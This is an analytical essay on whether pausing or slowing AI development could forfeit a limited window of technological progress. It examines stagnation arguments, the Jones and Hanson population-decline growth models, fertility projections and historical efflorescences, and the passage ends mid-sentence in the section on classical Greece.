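# Slowing AI development and the risk of missing a window of technological progress

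## What does it mean to miss a window of technological progress?

A window of technological progress is a limited period in which technology can advance rapidly, after which progress slows greatly or stops. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) fear that humanity may be in such a window and could waste it. They argue that deliberately slowing AI uses up some of the available time. People may never achieve what they have not achieved by the time the window closes. The window is followed by stagnation, a period of decades or more in which technology hardly advances although civilisation survives.

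Those who want to slow AI are mostly worried about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They fear that companies will build AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do) before anyone knows how to control it. They expect superintelligence to follow, which is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the rate of AI progress, including a ban. A pause is a slowdown that stops some or all development of the most advanced ("frontier") AI and that its supporters intend to be temporary.

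Proposed pauses vary widely in length. In March 2023, industry leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, but according to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), no pause followed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a worldwide halt and says that even five years might not be enough, though it might reduce the risk substantially.

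### An early statement and the first reply

An early statement of the argument is *Why safety is not safe* (June 2009), posted by the user rwallace on LessWrong, a web forum about bias and errors of reasoning. The post opens with a short story set on 14 June 3009. A librarian travelling by horse and cart has read an old book from what his people call the Age of Legends, full of plans to build cities in the sky and sail for the stars. He wants to know what ended that civilisation. A global catastrophe should have left traces in the ground and in the archives, but there are none. He dies in bed forty years later without an answer. The sun slowly brightens, the climate drifts away from the one in which humans evolved, and humanity dies out without ever having left for the stars.

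This story of stagnation has no villain, and rwallace gives an evolutionary reason why readers find that unsatisfying. Early humans could do something about a leopard or an enemy tribesman but almost nothing about malaria or old age, so natural selection made people alert to violent threats. On this account, people react at once to the thought that a new technology might kill them but hardly notice the danger of going without it. Stagnation could then set in without anyone recognising it, as rwallace thinks it did in Ming China, which gave up its ocean-going fleets for reasons that scholars still dispute. In the past, when one civilisation faltered, another carried on, but a globalised world may soon have no outsiders left to do that. The post's central claim is therefore that nobody knows when the present window will close, or whether it would ever open again.

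The evolutionary account, if it is right, explains why people might underrate stagnation, but it gives no reason to think stagnation is likely. rwallace also does not estimate how long the window will last (the economist Robin Hanson later did, based on falling population). One commenter on *Why safety is not safe* raised this problem, arguing that holding back a particular technology might raise the risk of stagnation slightly while lowering the risk from that technology by far more. Unless rwallace could give some reason to expect otherwise, the commenter wrote, there was "no real case, just attempts at poetry".

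The reply can be put in symbols. Suppose that holding a technology back raises the probability of permanent stagnation by *s* and lowers the probability of extinction by *e*. If the two outcomes are about equally bad, holding back is worthwhile whenever *e* is larger than *s*. A closing window makes *s* larger, but someone still has to estimate both numbers. Another commenter, Z. M. Davis, thought the whole disagreement was about these estimates. In Davis's view, getting the first AGI exactly right matters more than anything else if it could become vastly powerful very quickly, while speed matters most if the risks from AI and other new technologies are negligible and the future consists of ordinary space colonisation. Davis called this largely an empirical issue, which seems correct, though a third commenter doubted that any earthly method could resolve it.

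*Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a post on the Progress Forum, disputes the assumption that if technology stops advancing, society will also stay the same and remain as safe as it is now. The assumption is false, but choosing between stasis and progress still means trading one set of risks for another, and in a given case the risks of progress may be greater.

### Delay cost and forfeiture

Suppose researchers are on course to cure a disease that kills a million people a year, and a slowdown delays the cure by ten years. Ten million people die whom the earlier cure would have saved. After that, the world has the cure, just as it would have without the slowdown. Those ten million deaths are the delay cost, the loss people suffer when the same benefits arrive later.

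Now suppose that the window closes during the slowdown and researchers never find the cure. A million people die every year for as long as humanity and the disease both last. This is forfeiture, the loss of benefits that never arrive because the window closed first. rwallace appeals to both kinds of loss. The post claims that more than fifty million people die each year for lack of better technology, which is a delay cost if the technology eventually comes. It also ranks the closing of the window above every other reason for haste, which is a claim about forfeiture.

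Forfeiting a benefit can lose far more than delaying it. If a benefit is worth *b* a year and people would have enjoyed it for *H* years, a delay of *D* years loses about *b* × *D* and forfeiture loses *b* × *H*. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies threats to humanity's future, told Andy Fitch in an interview that humanity would have about a million years left if it lasted as long as a typical species. Over a million years, forfeiture would lose 100,000 times as much as a ten-year delay. A ten-year slowdown that added one chance in 100,000 of forfeiture would therefore double its expected loss. But a long future also strengthens the case for a slowdown that reduces the risk of extinction, since extinction ends the benefit for good too. Removing one chance in 100,000 of extinction would cancel the extra loss.

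Which loss a slowdown causes depends on how three lengths of time compare: the years researchers need to reach the benefit at full speed (*N*), the years the slowdown adds (*D*), and the years left in the window (*L*).

| Case | Condition | Example with *N* = 20 and *D* = 10 | Result of the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long window | *N* + *D* ≤ *L* | *L* = 40 | The cure comes ten years late |
| Window of middling length | *N* ≤ *L* < *N* + *D* | *L* = 25 | The cure never comes |
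| Short window | *L* < *N* | *L* = 15 | None: the cure would not have come anyway |

A shorter window does not always strengthen the case for speed. If the window is too short for researchers to reach the benefit even at full speed, hurrying will not help them reach it unless it raises that maximum speed.

### Stagnation as an existential catastrophe

The usual definitions of existential risk can include a world in which everyone goes on living, as well as human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development", and his classification includes permanent stagnation. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) describes the loss of potential as humanity becoming stuck with a bad set of futures. A review in Notre Dame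 Philosophical Reviews lists his three forms of this loss: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, and permanent dystopia.

Stagnation fits Bostrom's wording better than Ord's list. A stagnant civilisation has not collapsed, and it is not obviously a dystopia, by which Ord means a civilisation that is intact but in a terrible form, "with little or no value". A world that stayed at today's living standards for ever would contain a great deal of value, and would count as a catastrophe only by comparison with what people might have had instead.

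In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths along which civilisation could realistically develop. He also quotes a simple way to measure the loss, which is to compare the best future still open to humanity with the best one open before. By that measure, stagnation is an existential catastrophe if it is permanent and the futures it rules out were far better. Stagnation that people can end leaves the best future open, however long they wait. Carlsmith notes that if potential means the value people can expect from the future, mere bad news, such as a discovery that the universe is smaller than they thought, could also count as a catastrophe. Learning that progress was always going to run out would be bad news of this kind, but a slowdown does damage only if faster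 work would have got humanity through the window.

A stagnant civilisation might also die out. *The Risks of Stagnation*, an article in Works in Progress, argues that humanity may already be advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet advanced enough to care sufficiently about safety. If growth stopped now, that level of danger would persist until a nuclear war or an environmental disaster destroyed civilisation. If a civilisation faces a one in a thousand chance of destruction each year it survives, it has about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and almost no chance of lasting ten thousand. This conclusion assumes that the risk stays constant, but people can also reduce it without new technology, for example through treaties.

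Ord worries mainly about catastrophes that reckless progress could cause. But in the interview with Fitch, he also warned that institutions determined never to fail even once might become overprotective and diminish humanity's potential without anyone noticing. This is close to the fear behind the librarian's story.

### Does a world without advanced AI stagnate?

A 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, which serves a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, applies these definitions to AI. It is written for longtermists, who hold that future people matter morally, that there could be vastly many of them, and that people today can influence how their lives go. The essayist thinks longtermists should worry about the possibility that nobody ever develops advanced AI, defined as at least systems that can make plans and act on them with strategic awareness.

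The essayist compares a future in which misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with its builders' goals) destroys humanity this century with one in which people decide that AI is too risky and never build it. The first future has zero value. In the second, people live on Earth for another 100,000 years, about as well as they do now, until a supervolcano or an asteroid kills them. The essayist supposes that this future realises one billionth of the value that was possible. Compared with a future that realises half of that value, a billionth is almost the same as zero, so the essayist considers stagnation and extinction moral losses of similar size.

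The billionth is an assumption, not an estimate. With eight billion people living about 80 years each, 100,000 years of stagnation would hold some ten trillion lives. For that to be a billionth of the potential, the full potential must equal about 10²² such lives, far more than Earth could support before the sun makes it uninhabitable. Equating stagnation with extinction therefore assumes that humanity could otherwise settle other star systems, or that future lives could be immensely better than present ones, and that the people of that future count equally. *Existential risk is badly named*, another post on the same forum, cautions that a person's ethical views affect how much stagnation matters far more than they affect how bad extinction is. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today will see a very large difference between all of them dying and all of them living on as before.

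Some people would choose the stagnant world. A forum member who signs as H.F. asked why humanity should not accept a future of more than 10,000 years in which AGI never arrives and everyone still dies within about a century of birth. Most of the effective altruists H.F. had discussed this with thought such a future undesirable, or at least worse than it could be.

The 2025 essay's stronger claim is that a future without advanced AI would be one of perpetual stagnation. The reason it gives is that protecting against every natural catastrophe, creating an economy without scarcity and settling beyond the solar system are all far beyond present human abilities. That may be true, but human abilities can grow without advanced AI. People got from the first farms to the Moon without it, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. In a 2009 post, rwallace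 thought that continued rapid progress might bring the means to colonise the solar system within the century, and did not make AI a condition.

The essay also contains a remark that works against its conclusion. The essayist writes that AI could greatly speed up scientific projects that might otherwise take millennia of cumulative effort. But a civilisation with 100,000 years ahead of it has time for many such projects, so on those figures much of the loss from doing without AI would be delay. To show that the loss would be permanent, the essayist needs a reason why research would stop before the slow route succeeds. Population decline or the exhaustion of easily mined resources might stop it, but the essay does not argue for either. At one point the essayist makes a weaker claim, that without AI the chance of a flourishing long-term future falls so low as to make it practically infeasible.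 This claim also requires an explanation of why research without AI would stop short.

Fear of AI is a weak candidate for that role. In the essay's scenario, people would have to keep refusing to build AI for 100,000 years, or about four thousand generations, and any one of those generations could change its mind. In January 2024, H.F. added a note to the post on accepting the human condition, saying that after discussions with other forum members, H.F. no longer thought it realistic to stall technological progress permanently. One person's change of mind is slight evidence, but the difficulty is real, and it counts against the essayist's scenario as much as against H.F.'s hopes. The essay ends by warning that pauses raise the probability of stagnation. They may, but a pause that people mean to end would have to become permanent, or last until something other than fear had closed the window.

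### Four questions

Four questions decide whether slowing AI could forfeit the future or would only postpone it.

**Does a window exist?** *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) sets out several paths technology could take: continued exponential growth, steadier growth, stagnation, or cycles of fast and slow progress. The rapid growth of the last few centuries may be an anomaly that levels off this century. If progress can instead continue indefinitely at a reasonable pace, a temporary slowdown delays the benefits but forfeits few of them.

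A ten-year pause could still leave researchers enough time if the window lasts several centuries, but it might not if the window lasts thirty years, depending on how many of those years they need.

A window of technological progress might reopen after it has closed. If technology revived after five centuries of stagnation, humanity as a whole would have suffered a very long delay, but everyone who lived and died in those centuries would have lost the benefits for good. rwallace left open whether a window can reopen, and commenters on the post disagreed about whether a collapsed civilisation could rebuild.

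Whether a slowdown of AI would outlast the window depends only partly on how long the slowdown lasts. People could continue other research in the meantime, though some of it may need AI more than the rest. The answer also depends on whether governments that had stopped AI development would allow it to start again.

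## Why might a shrinking population close the window?

The window of progress could close if the world runs short of people to make discoveries. Birth rates have fallen in almost every country. If the world's population peaks this century and then keeps shrinking, the number of people who can do research will shrink too. The economists Charles Jones of Stanford University and Robin Hanson of George Mason University have calculated how much progress would remain. Under their formulas, all the progress made after the decline begins would equal about 30 to 100 years of progress at today's pace.

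### From fewer births to fewer ideas

Any number of people can use an idea at once, which makes ideas unlike most goods. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, the slides for a talk at the Hoover Institution, Jones (2021) contrasts a barrel of oil, which only one person can use, with the invention of the mRNA vaccine against COVID-19, which everyone can use. A single invention can raise incomes everywhere, so a larger population tends to make each person richer because it has more inventors.

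A constant number of researchers could sustain steady progress if each of them stayed equally productive. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this by dividing growth into two factors, the effective number of researchers and the growth each produces. In the industries, products and firms they examined, research effort had risen substantially while research productivity had fallen sharply. One of their examples is Moore's law, the doubling of the density of computer chips about every two years. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, an increase of 6 to 7% a year. *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline* (2017), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, adds crop yields and medicine to the fields in which research spending has to keep rising.

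The argument from population holds even if "harder" is the wrong word. Whatever the reason, keeping growth at a steady percentage has taken an ever larger research workforce, and growth will slow once that workforce stops expanding. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes a fair objection to the wording. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first one did. On this view, it is hardly surprising that the next doubling takes more people, and it is odd to treat exponential growth as normal.

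Countries can increase the number of researchers for a while by moving people into research from other jobs. Eventually only a growing population can supply more, and a population needs about 2.1 births per woman to hold steady. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022), which grew out of this work, cites UN figures from 2019 that put the rate at 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. Whether families average slightly more or slightly fewer than two children determines whether the world's population grows or shrinks towards zero, though, as Jones remarks in the slides, there is nothing special about that difference for an individual family.

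### Jones's "Empty Planet"

Jones's model needs only two quantities, the stock of ideas (*A*) and the population (*N*). Income per person rises with the stock of ideas, here in direct proportion to it. Everybody has ideas while working, so the whole population counts as researchers. Jones starts from a type of growth model that goes back to Paul Romer, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on ideas and growth. In a Romer-type model, each person adds the same percentage to knowledge every year, however much people already know:

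growth rate of *A* = *α* × *N*

Here *α* is a constant. With a steady population the growth rate is steady too, and incomes rise exponentially for ever. Now suppose that the population shrinks by a fixed percentage *η* each year. The growth rate of ideas then shrinks by the same percentage. If growth starts at a rate *g*, all the growth that will ever take place adds up to *g*/*η*, and income per person levels off at

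final income = present income × e^(*g*/*η*)

where e is about 2.718. Jones's slides take income growth of 2% a year and a population that falls by 1% a year. Growth is 2% in the first year, 1.98% in the next, and so on downwards. Added up for ever, this is as much growth as 100 years at a steady 2% would bring, and income stops at e², about 7.4 times today's level. In the article Jones starts from growth of 1% a year, which gives 2.7 times.

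This model leaves out what Bloom and colleagues found. Jones therefore also works through a "semi-endogenous" model, in which each percentage gain in knowledge takes more work as knowledge accumulates:

growth rate of *A* = *α* × *N* / *A*^β

The number β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and Bloom and colleagues estimate it at about 3. With that value, it follows from the equation that *A*³ goes up each year by an amount proportional to the population. When income is growing by 2% a year, *A*³ is growing by about 6%. A population that shrinks by 1% a year will do as much research over its entire future as today's population would do in 100 years, so *A*³ has another 600% to rise, which takes it to seven times its present level. Income follows *A* rather than *A*³, and the cube root of seven is about 1.9. The general formula is

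final income = present income × (1 + β*g*/*η*)^(1/β)

When progress ends, people are therefore 7.4 times as rich as people today in the Romer-type model and 1.9 times as rich in the semi-endogenous one. Steady growth of 2% a year would produce that 1.9-fold increase in 32 years. The semi-endogenous figure rises to about 2.5 with Bloom and colleagues' estimates that allow for diminishing returns when more people do research at once. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity has fallen wherever they looked, so the semi-endogenous figures deserve more weight.

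The semi-endogenous model's results also depend less on how fast the population shrinks. Jones thinks real populations will probably shrink by 1% a year or less. At 0.5% a year, the Romer-type model would let income reach 55 times today's level, which is hardly stagnation. In the semi-endogenous model, slowing the decline from 1% to 0.5% only raises the ceiling from 1.9 times today's income to about 2.4 times.

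Much of the remaining progress would come early. In the example with 2% growth and 1% decline, half of the rise in income takes about 43 years in the semi-endogenous model and about 126 years in the Romer-type one. (Jones's article prints longer half-lives, of 85 to 133 years and about 250 years, but these fit a population that falls by 0.5% a year, not the 1% he states.)

Incomes stagnate in this way only if the population never stops shrinking. If it settled at any constant level, however small, people would keep adding ideas and incomes would rise without limit, though ever more slowly. Jones also shows that a society can act too late to end the decline. The more knowledge there is per person, the less the ideas of one extra child add to it. A government that encourages larger families soon enough can bring about lasting growth in both population and income, but after a long delay even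 the best policy may leave the population shrinking.

Jones describes this as a study of one force, not a prediction. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, his slides on Jones's paper, Sam Kortum of Yale University (2022) questioned whether the outcome is bad. He found it wistful to imagine the last million people on Earth, but was not sure he cared if they were only 2.7 times richer than people today. In this model, stagnation does not make anyone poorer than people are now. The loss is what further discoveries would have brought and the people who are never born.

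### Hanson's estimate

In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson ties innovation to the size of the world economy instead of the number of people. People try the easiest and most rewarding innovations first, which should slow growth, but a richer world that knows more can pursue more ideas, which should speed it up. Growth has been roughly exponential except for rare jumps, so Hanson infers that these two effects roughly cancel out. If the economy shrank to 40% of its peak, for example, innovation would run at no more than 40% of its peak rate. Hanson expects some further damage from an older workforce and the loss of economies of scale, though he grants that a smaller population would inherit more capital per person and suffer less congestion.

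Hanson quantifies this in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* on Overcoming Bias. He assumes that the economy grows exponentially until it peaks and then shrinks exponentially forever. He then asks how long an economy that kept growing would take to produce as much as the shrinking one produces over its entire future.

Let the economy have size 1 at the peak. If it doubled every *D* years, its total output over the next *T* years would be

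(*D* / ln 2) × (2^(*T*/*D*) − 1)

If it halves every *H* years instead, its total output over all future time is *H* / ln 2. Setting the two totals equal and cancelling ln 2 gives 2^(*T*/*D*) = 1 + *H*/*D*, and therefore

*T* = *D* × log₂(1 + *H*/*D*)

Hanson measures *T* in years-equivalent, each being the innovation that one year would bring if the economy kept growing at its past rate. He uses 23.9 years for *D*, the average doubling time of the world economy since 1980, and the population's halving time for *H*, assuming 30-year generations. If *H* is 60, then 1 + *H*/*D* is 3.51, which is 1.81 doublings, so *T* is 1.81 × 23.9, or about 43. He then adds 30 because he assumes that the decline starts in 30 years.

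| Halving time *H* (years) | Births per woman | Innovation after the peak (years-equivalent) | Total including 30 years of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.05 | 28 | 58 |
| 60 | 1.48 | 43 | 73 |
| 120 | 1.77 | 62 | 92 |

(Hanson gives 1.68 births for a halving time of 120 years, but that figure fits a replacement rate of 2.0, not the 2.1 behind his other two.)

Because the formula uses a logarithm, its results vary much less than the rate of decline does. A population that shrinks four times as slowly gains only the equivalent of 34 more years of innovation. The date of the peak matters more, since every year of growth before it counts in full. Hanson concludes that people should expect at most a century's worth of further innovation, and perhaps only half a century's. He thinks the formula somewhat overestimates future innovation, because a real economy would slow before it started to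 shrink.

After the peak, a year-equivalent takes longer than a calendar year. With a halving time of 60 years, the first 60 years of decline bring 28 of the remaining 43 years-equivalent, and the other 15 are spread over all the time after that. One reader of the Overcoming Bias post objected to Hanson's claim that innovation grinds to a halt, because on these assumptions it only slows. The reader is strictly right, since knowledge keeps rising for ever. But it never passes a fixed ceiling, and after a few centuries the slow growth would be hard to distinguish from a halt.

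Hanson's formula is Jones's semi-endogenous result in different notation. If β is 3, steady income growth of 2% a year requires research effort to grow by 6% a year, doubling about every 11.6 years. With *D* at 11.6 and a population that shrinks by 1% a year (so that *H* is about 69), the formula gives 32 years-equivalent, the same as Jones's 1.9 times. Hanson's own *D* of 23.9 gives 47. The results differ because the two economists disagree about how fast research effort must grow to keep progress steady. Another of Hanson's readers proposed a more generous count of 150 years of innovation at the present annual rate. That reader took the shrinking economy's output to be worth twice *H*, but it is worth 1.44 times *H*, so the total should be 117 years. The count also assumes that a given effort always brings the same progress, as in the Romer-type model.

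A third reader doubted that innovation per calendar year matters at all. If the population and its rate of innovation both halve, only half as many people are waiting for each discovery, and each person sees as much progress in a lifetime as before. This answers the concern about the harm from delay, provided that ideas do not become harder to find, but it does not answer the concern about losing discoveries permanently. A population that shrinks forever contains only a finite number of future lives, so anything those people do not discover will never be discovered.

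Hanson discusses AI only briefly in the post. He thought it would be quite a challenge to reach human-level AI before innovation faded, and that policies to slow AI would only make the deadline harder to meet. He said the same of life extension and artificial wombs. The post is undated, but it places a point 73.3 years ahead at about 2097, so he must have written it around late 2023. His doubts about human-level AI therefore predate almost three years of progress in the field, though his calculation of the deadline does not depend on those doubts.

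### When will the population peak?

Hanson's assumption implies that the population will peak in about 2054. The UN (2024) expects the peak thirty years later. Its central projection has the population growing from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falling to 10.2 billion by 2100. ThePrint reports that the UN put the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from 30% a decade earlier. The US Census Bureau's projection is even further from Hanson's, at 10.9 billion people in 2100. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) cites that figure, along with three estimates of current world fertility between 2.2 and 2.3 births per woman.

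In August 2026, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argued in the paper *Terra Incognita* that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility, for the first time in its history. According to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, they put the world's replacement rate at about 2.20 births per woman instead of the usual 2.1, because death rates and the ratio of boys to girls differ between countries. The UN estimates fertility in 2026 at 2.23, but the economists adjusted this for recent birth registrations in countries such as Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines, and arrived at no more than 2.19.

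The two economists acknowledge that a gap of 0.01 is smaller than the likely error. Many countries register births incompletely, and in an interview in Thompson's *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, Fernández-Villaverde places the crossing in 2023. The exact year matters little for the window compared with the trend, for which the paper has stronger evidence. It separates fertility in 236 countries and territories since 1950 into a component common to all of them and a trend specific to each. The common component peaked in 1978. The national trends pointed downwards in 219 places, and none of them was levelling off, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026).

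Much of the fall in fertility has been in low- and middle-income countries, which many people expected to keep the world's population growing. Fertility in 2025 was 0.87 children per woman in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia and 1.51 in Mexico. Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson that if Thailand's fertility stayed at about 0.8 for 200 years without immigration, its population would fall from 63 million to 2 million, halving every 40 years.

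The two economists think none of the usual explanations fits this pattern, so they offer a conjecture. Modern life, with its long education and formal careers, makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. Because children come in whole numbers, a country's fertility rate can drop from 1.8 to 1.3 if only a few more couples stop at one or have none. Nothing in an economy then pushes the rate back up to 2.1. Marginal Revolution adds that the 1978 peak may also reflect a delayed effect of birth control. In closing remarks that Sawyer (2026) reposted in *New Paper*, the economists guess that fertility will settle near 1 in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America, perhaps 1.5 in northern Europe, and 1.8 only in very religious societies. Hanson's table covers nearly the same range. If fertility later recovered, the window could reopen.

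Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the world's population to peak at around nine billion in about 2056 if current trends continue. That is close to the UN's low scenario, in which the population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), falls to 7.0 billion by 2100. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, does not expect the UN to lower its central projection that far, but the UN has already cut its projection for 2100 from 11.21 billion in the 2015 edition to 10.18 billion in the 2024 edition.

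Few projections go far enough into the future to show how fast the population would decline. *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), from IIASA, an international research institute in Austria, describes one that runs to 2300. In its central scenario, where fertility settles at 1.75 children per woman, the population peaks around 2080, barely changes by 2100 and then falls by 58% over two centuries, to about 4.2 billion. That is a halving time of about 160 years, longer than any Hanson considered. Other scenarios end with between one billion and more than 15 billion people, and the one with the most people has no lasting decline that would close the window before 2300.

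When these projections are put into Hanson's formula, counting from 2026, a peak in 2056 leaves his range of 58 to 92 years-equivalent unchanged. The UN's central projection of a peak in 2084 raises the range to between 86 and 120, and IIASA's central scenario gives about 125. Hanson's claim that less than a century of innovation remains therefore depends on an early peak. The claim that some limit exists depends only on the population declining forever, which no projection can establish because the longest ends in 2300.

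### Could fewer people produce as many ideas?

Most people who could have done research never had the chance. In a passage quoted in For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, Jones asks how many talented researchers the world has missed because China and India were underdeveloped and because barriers discouraged women from becoming inventors. If more people with the ability to do research became researchers, the research workforce could keep growing for decades after the population peaks.

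In the semi-endogenous example, if the number of researchers jumped tenfold tomorrow and then fell by 1% a year along with the population, income would still level off, but at about 3.9 times today's level instead of 1.9. The United States has already used up many such one-off gains. For Our Posterity reports an estimate that temporary changes of this kind account for 1.7 percentage points of the country's 2% annual growth since the 1950s. On that estimate, one-off changes can sustain growth for a lifetime, but little growth might be left once they run out.

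Better institutions would work in much the same way. One of Hanson's readers expected that far better support for innovators would lead to more innovation even if the population were a tenth of today's. Hanson had already written that firms and governments have long tried to promote innovation, without much success. Even if they did succeed, making researchers ten times as productive would have the same effect in the model as having ten times as many of them. Another reader pointed out that the Renaissance followed the Black Death, which the reader said killed half of Europe's population. But the reader conceded that the Renaissance was not mainly a period of technological innovation, and Europe's population recovered afterwards, so the example is weak evidence about a decline that does not stop.

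Ordinary capital is not much of a substitute for people either. Jones discusses models in which income per person keeps rising because fewer and fewer people share the same machines and buildings. For that to happen, the population must shrink faster than the capital wears out. Jones considers this implausible, because capital loses at least 3 to 5% of its value a year, while populations shrink by perhaps 1%. Hanson added capital to Jones's model and found that innovation still stopped.

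The best evidence against the whole argument comes from comparisons between countries. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) studied the worldwide fall in birth rates over the past seven decades. Countries with lower birth rates had faster growth in output per working-age adult, and their total output did not suffer. Within the United States, wages grew faster in areas with lower birth rates. Changes in education, women's employment or the share of farming did not explain these patterns.

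Acemoglu and colleagues argue that firms respond to a shortage of young workers by developing and adopting labour-saving technology. Places with lower birth rates had more patents for such technology, and their total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) also grew faster. To test whether the relationship was causal, the researchers used differences between countries in military and civilian deaths during the Second World War. They found that the effect came from a loss of young people rather than from a smaller population as such.

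These results are strong evidence against the idea that any country with few births must stagnate, but weaker evidence about a world in which the population is falling everywhere. A country can use ideas from abroad, so, as Jones notes, its long-run income depends on the number of people in all the countries that produce ideas. That number was rising over the period of the study. South Korea could have very few children and still benefit from research in America and China, but the world as a whole has nowhere else to import ideas from. Nobody has observed a long decline in the total population of the research-producing countries, so Jones and Hanson are extrapolating from growth to shrinkage, and their critics have no direct evidence against them.

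### AI that does research

Jones's slides end by asking whether AI could produce ideas, so that people are no longer necessary. In his equation this means adding to the population *N* a number *M* of AI systems, each of which does as much research as one person:

growth rate of *A* = *α* × (*N* + *M*) / *A*^β

*N* still falls towards zero as the population declines, but research no longer falls with it. People can copy software and build more chips, so *M* can grow while *N* shrinks. With β at 3, steady income growth of 2% a year needs *N* + *M* to grow by 6% a year, far faster than any human population could grow for long. Even a fixed number of AI researchers would remove the ceiling. If they matched today's research effort while the human population shrank by 1% a year, income would reach about 2.2 times its present level after 100 years and about 4.1 times after 1,000 years, and would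 keep rising.

AI that only helps human researchers would not remove the limit on income. If it made each researcher ten times as productive, income would level off at the same 3.9 times as it would with ten times as many researchers, because the number of researchers would still be shrinking toward zero. To remove the limit, AI has to carry on research with few people or none. Such a system would be AGI or close to it, which is the technology that supporters of a slowdown most want to hold back.

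The people who warn about population decline accept that AI could make their warning obsolete. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick write that AI could change their outlook. Hanson says the economy can keep growing if human-level AI becomes cheap enough before the decline goes too far. Wood Mackenzie expects shrinking workforces to increase the incentive to invest in automation, which fits what Acemoglu and colleagues found in the past.

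But people still have to invent this AI, and the chips it runs on are the very product that now takes 18 times as many researchers to improve at the old rate. If human-level AI is not ready when the economy peaks, there will be fewer people to work on it each year. Hanson goes as far as to say that solutions not found before the decline will probably never be found. His own formula is less severe. Take his middle case, with a peak in 30 years and a halving time of 60 years, and suppose that AI advances in step with innovation in general:

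| Innovation still needed for human-level AI (years-equivalent) | Calendar years until it arrives |
|---|---|
| 20 | 20 |
| 60 | about 100 |
| 70 | about 210 |
| 75 | never |

A slowdown would do the most harm if developing AI takes nearly all the innovation that a shrinking population can still produce. Losing even a little of that innovation could then mean that AI is never developed, rather than delayed by a century or two. If human-level AI is only 10 or 20 years' worth of innovation away, it would arrive before the population peaks, even with a pause of a few years.

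## How long have earlier periods of rapid progress lasted?

Jones and Hanson use models to forecast the future, but there are also historical cases of societies that advanced quickly for a while and then slowed. In the best-known cases, rapid progress lasted from about one century to six. None of these slowdowns ended progress for humanity as a whole, but people disagree about how reassuring that is now that rapid progress is worldwide.

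### Efflorescences

The historical sociologist Jack Goldstone calls such periods "efflorescences", a term he proposes as the opposite of "crisis" (quoted in DeLong, *Malthusian History Not Static*). In *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history* (2002), he argues that many economies outside the modern West went through spurts in which population, living standards and cities all grew and technology improved, contrary to the view that all of them had grown slowly or not at all. His examples include medieval Europe, the Dutch Golden Age and Qing China.

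An efflorescence is mainly an economic event, so it may not coincide with a window of technological progress. *Economic development in antiquity* (2023), by the historian Josiah Ober, treats ancient Greece as a long efflorescence but notes that its technology changed little. Conversely, *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), the Nobel Prize's background paper on that year's economics award, finds almost no lasting growth in British and Swedish incomes from the early 14th century to the start of the 18th, although those centuries brought the printing press and Newton's laws of motion.

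Estimates of how long efflorescences last depend on which periods qualify. The economist Bruno Caprettini (2025), in *Nobel Prize in Economics*, writes that those before 1800 lasted a few generations at most before war, disease or natural disaster "erased all progress". Greece's efflorescence is hard to fit into that rule because it lasted 500 years. Rodden (2022), in *Economic Development in Antiquity*, a set of comments on Ober's work, asked whether a period so much longer than three generations fits Goldstone's definition. "Erased" is also too strong, because algebra and printing outlived the societies that invented them.

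### Four episodes

Historians mark these periods mostly by dynasties and conquests, so the dates are rough.

| Episode | Approximate dates | Length | What advanced | Where progress continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Greece | 800–300 BCE | 500 years | Cities, housing, trade, philosophy | Hellenistic kingdoms, Rome |
| Islamic Golden Age | 750 to between 1100 and 1400 | 350–650 years | Algebra, optics, automatic machines | Western Europe |
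| Song China | 960–1279 | 320 years | Coal-fired ironmaking, printing, gunpowder | Later China, Europe |
| Dutch Republic | 1580s–1670s | 90 years | Windmills, land drainage, shipping | Britain |

Between 600 and 300 BCE, Greece reached levels of population and consumption that it did not reach again until the early twentieth century, according to rough estimates in Ober's paper for the Hoover Institution. Ober attributes the growth to competition among city-states and to institutions that served ordinary citizens. The growth may have ended because Macedonia and then Rome conquered the city-states and removed that competition, or because growth with so little new technology behind it could not last. Greek science continued to advance after the economy slowed, with Archimedes and Eratosthenes both working in the century after 300 BCE. Ober notes that Greek learning later profoundly influenced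 Rome, medieval Islam and the European Renaissance.

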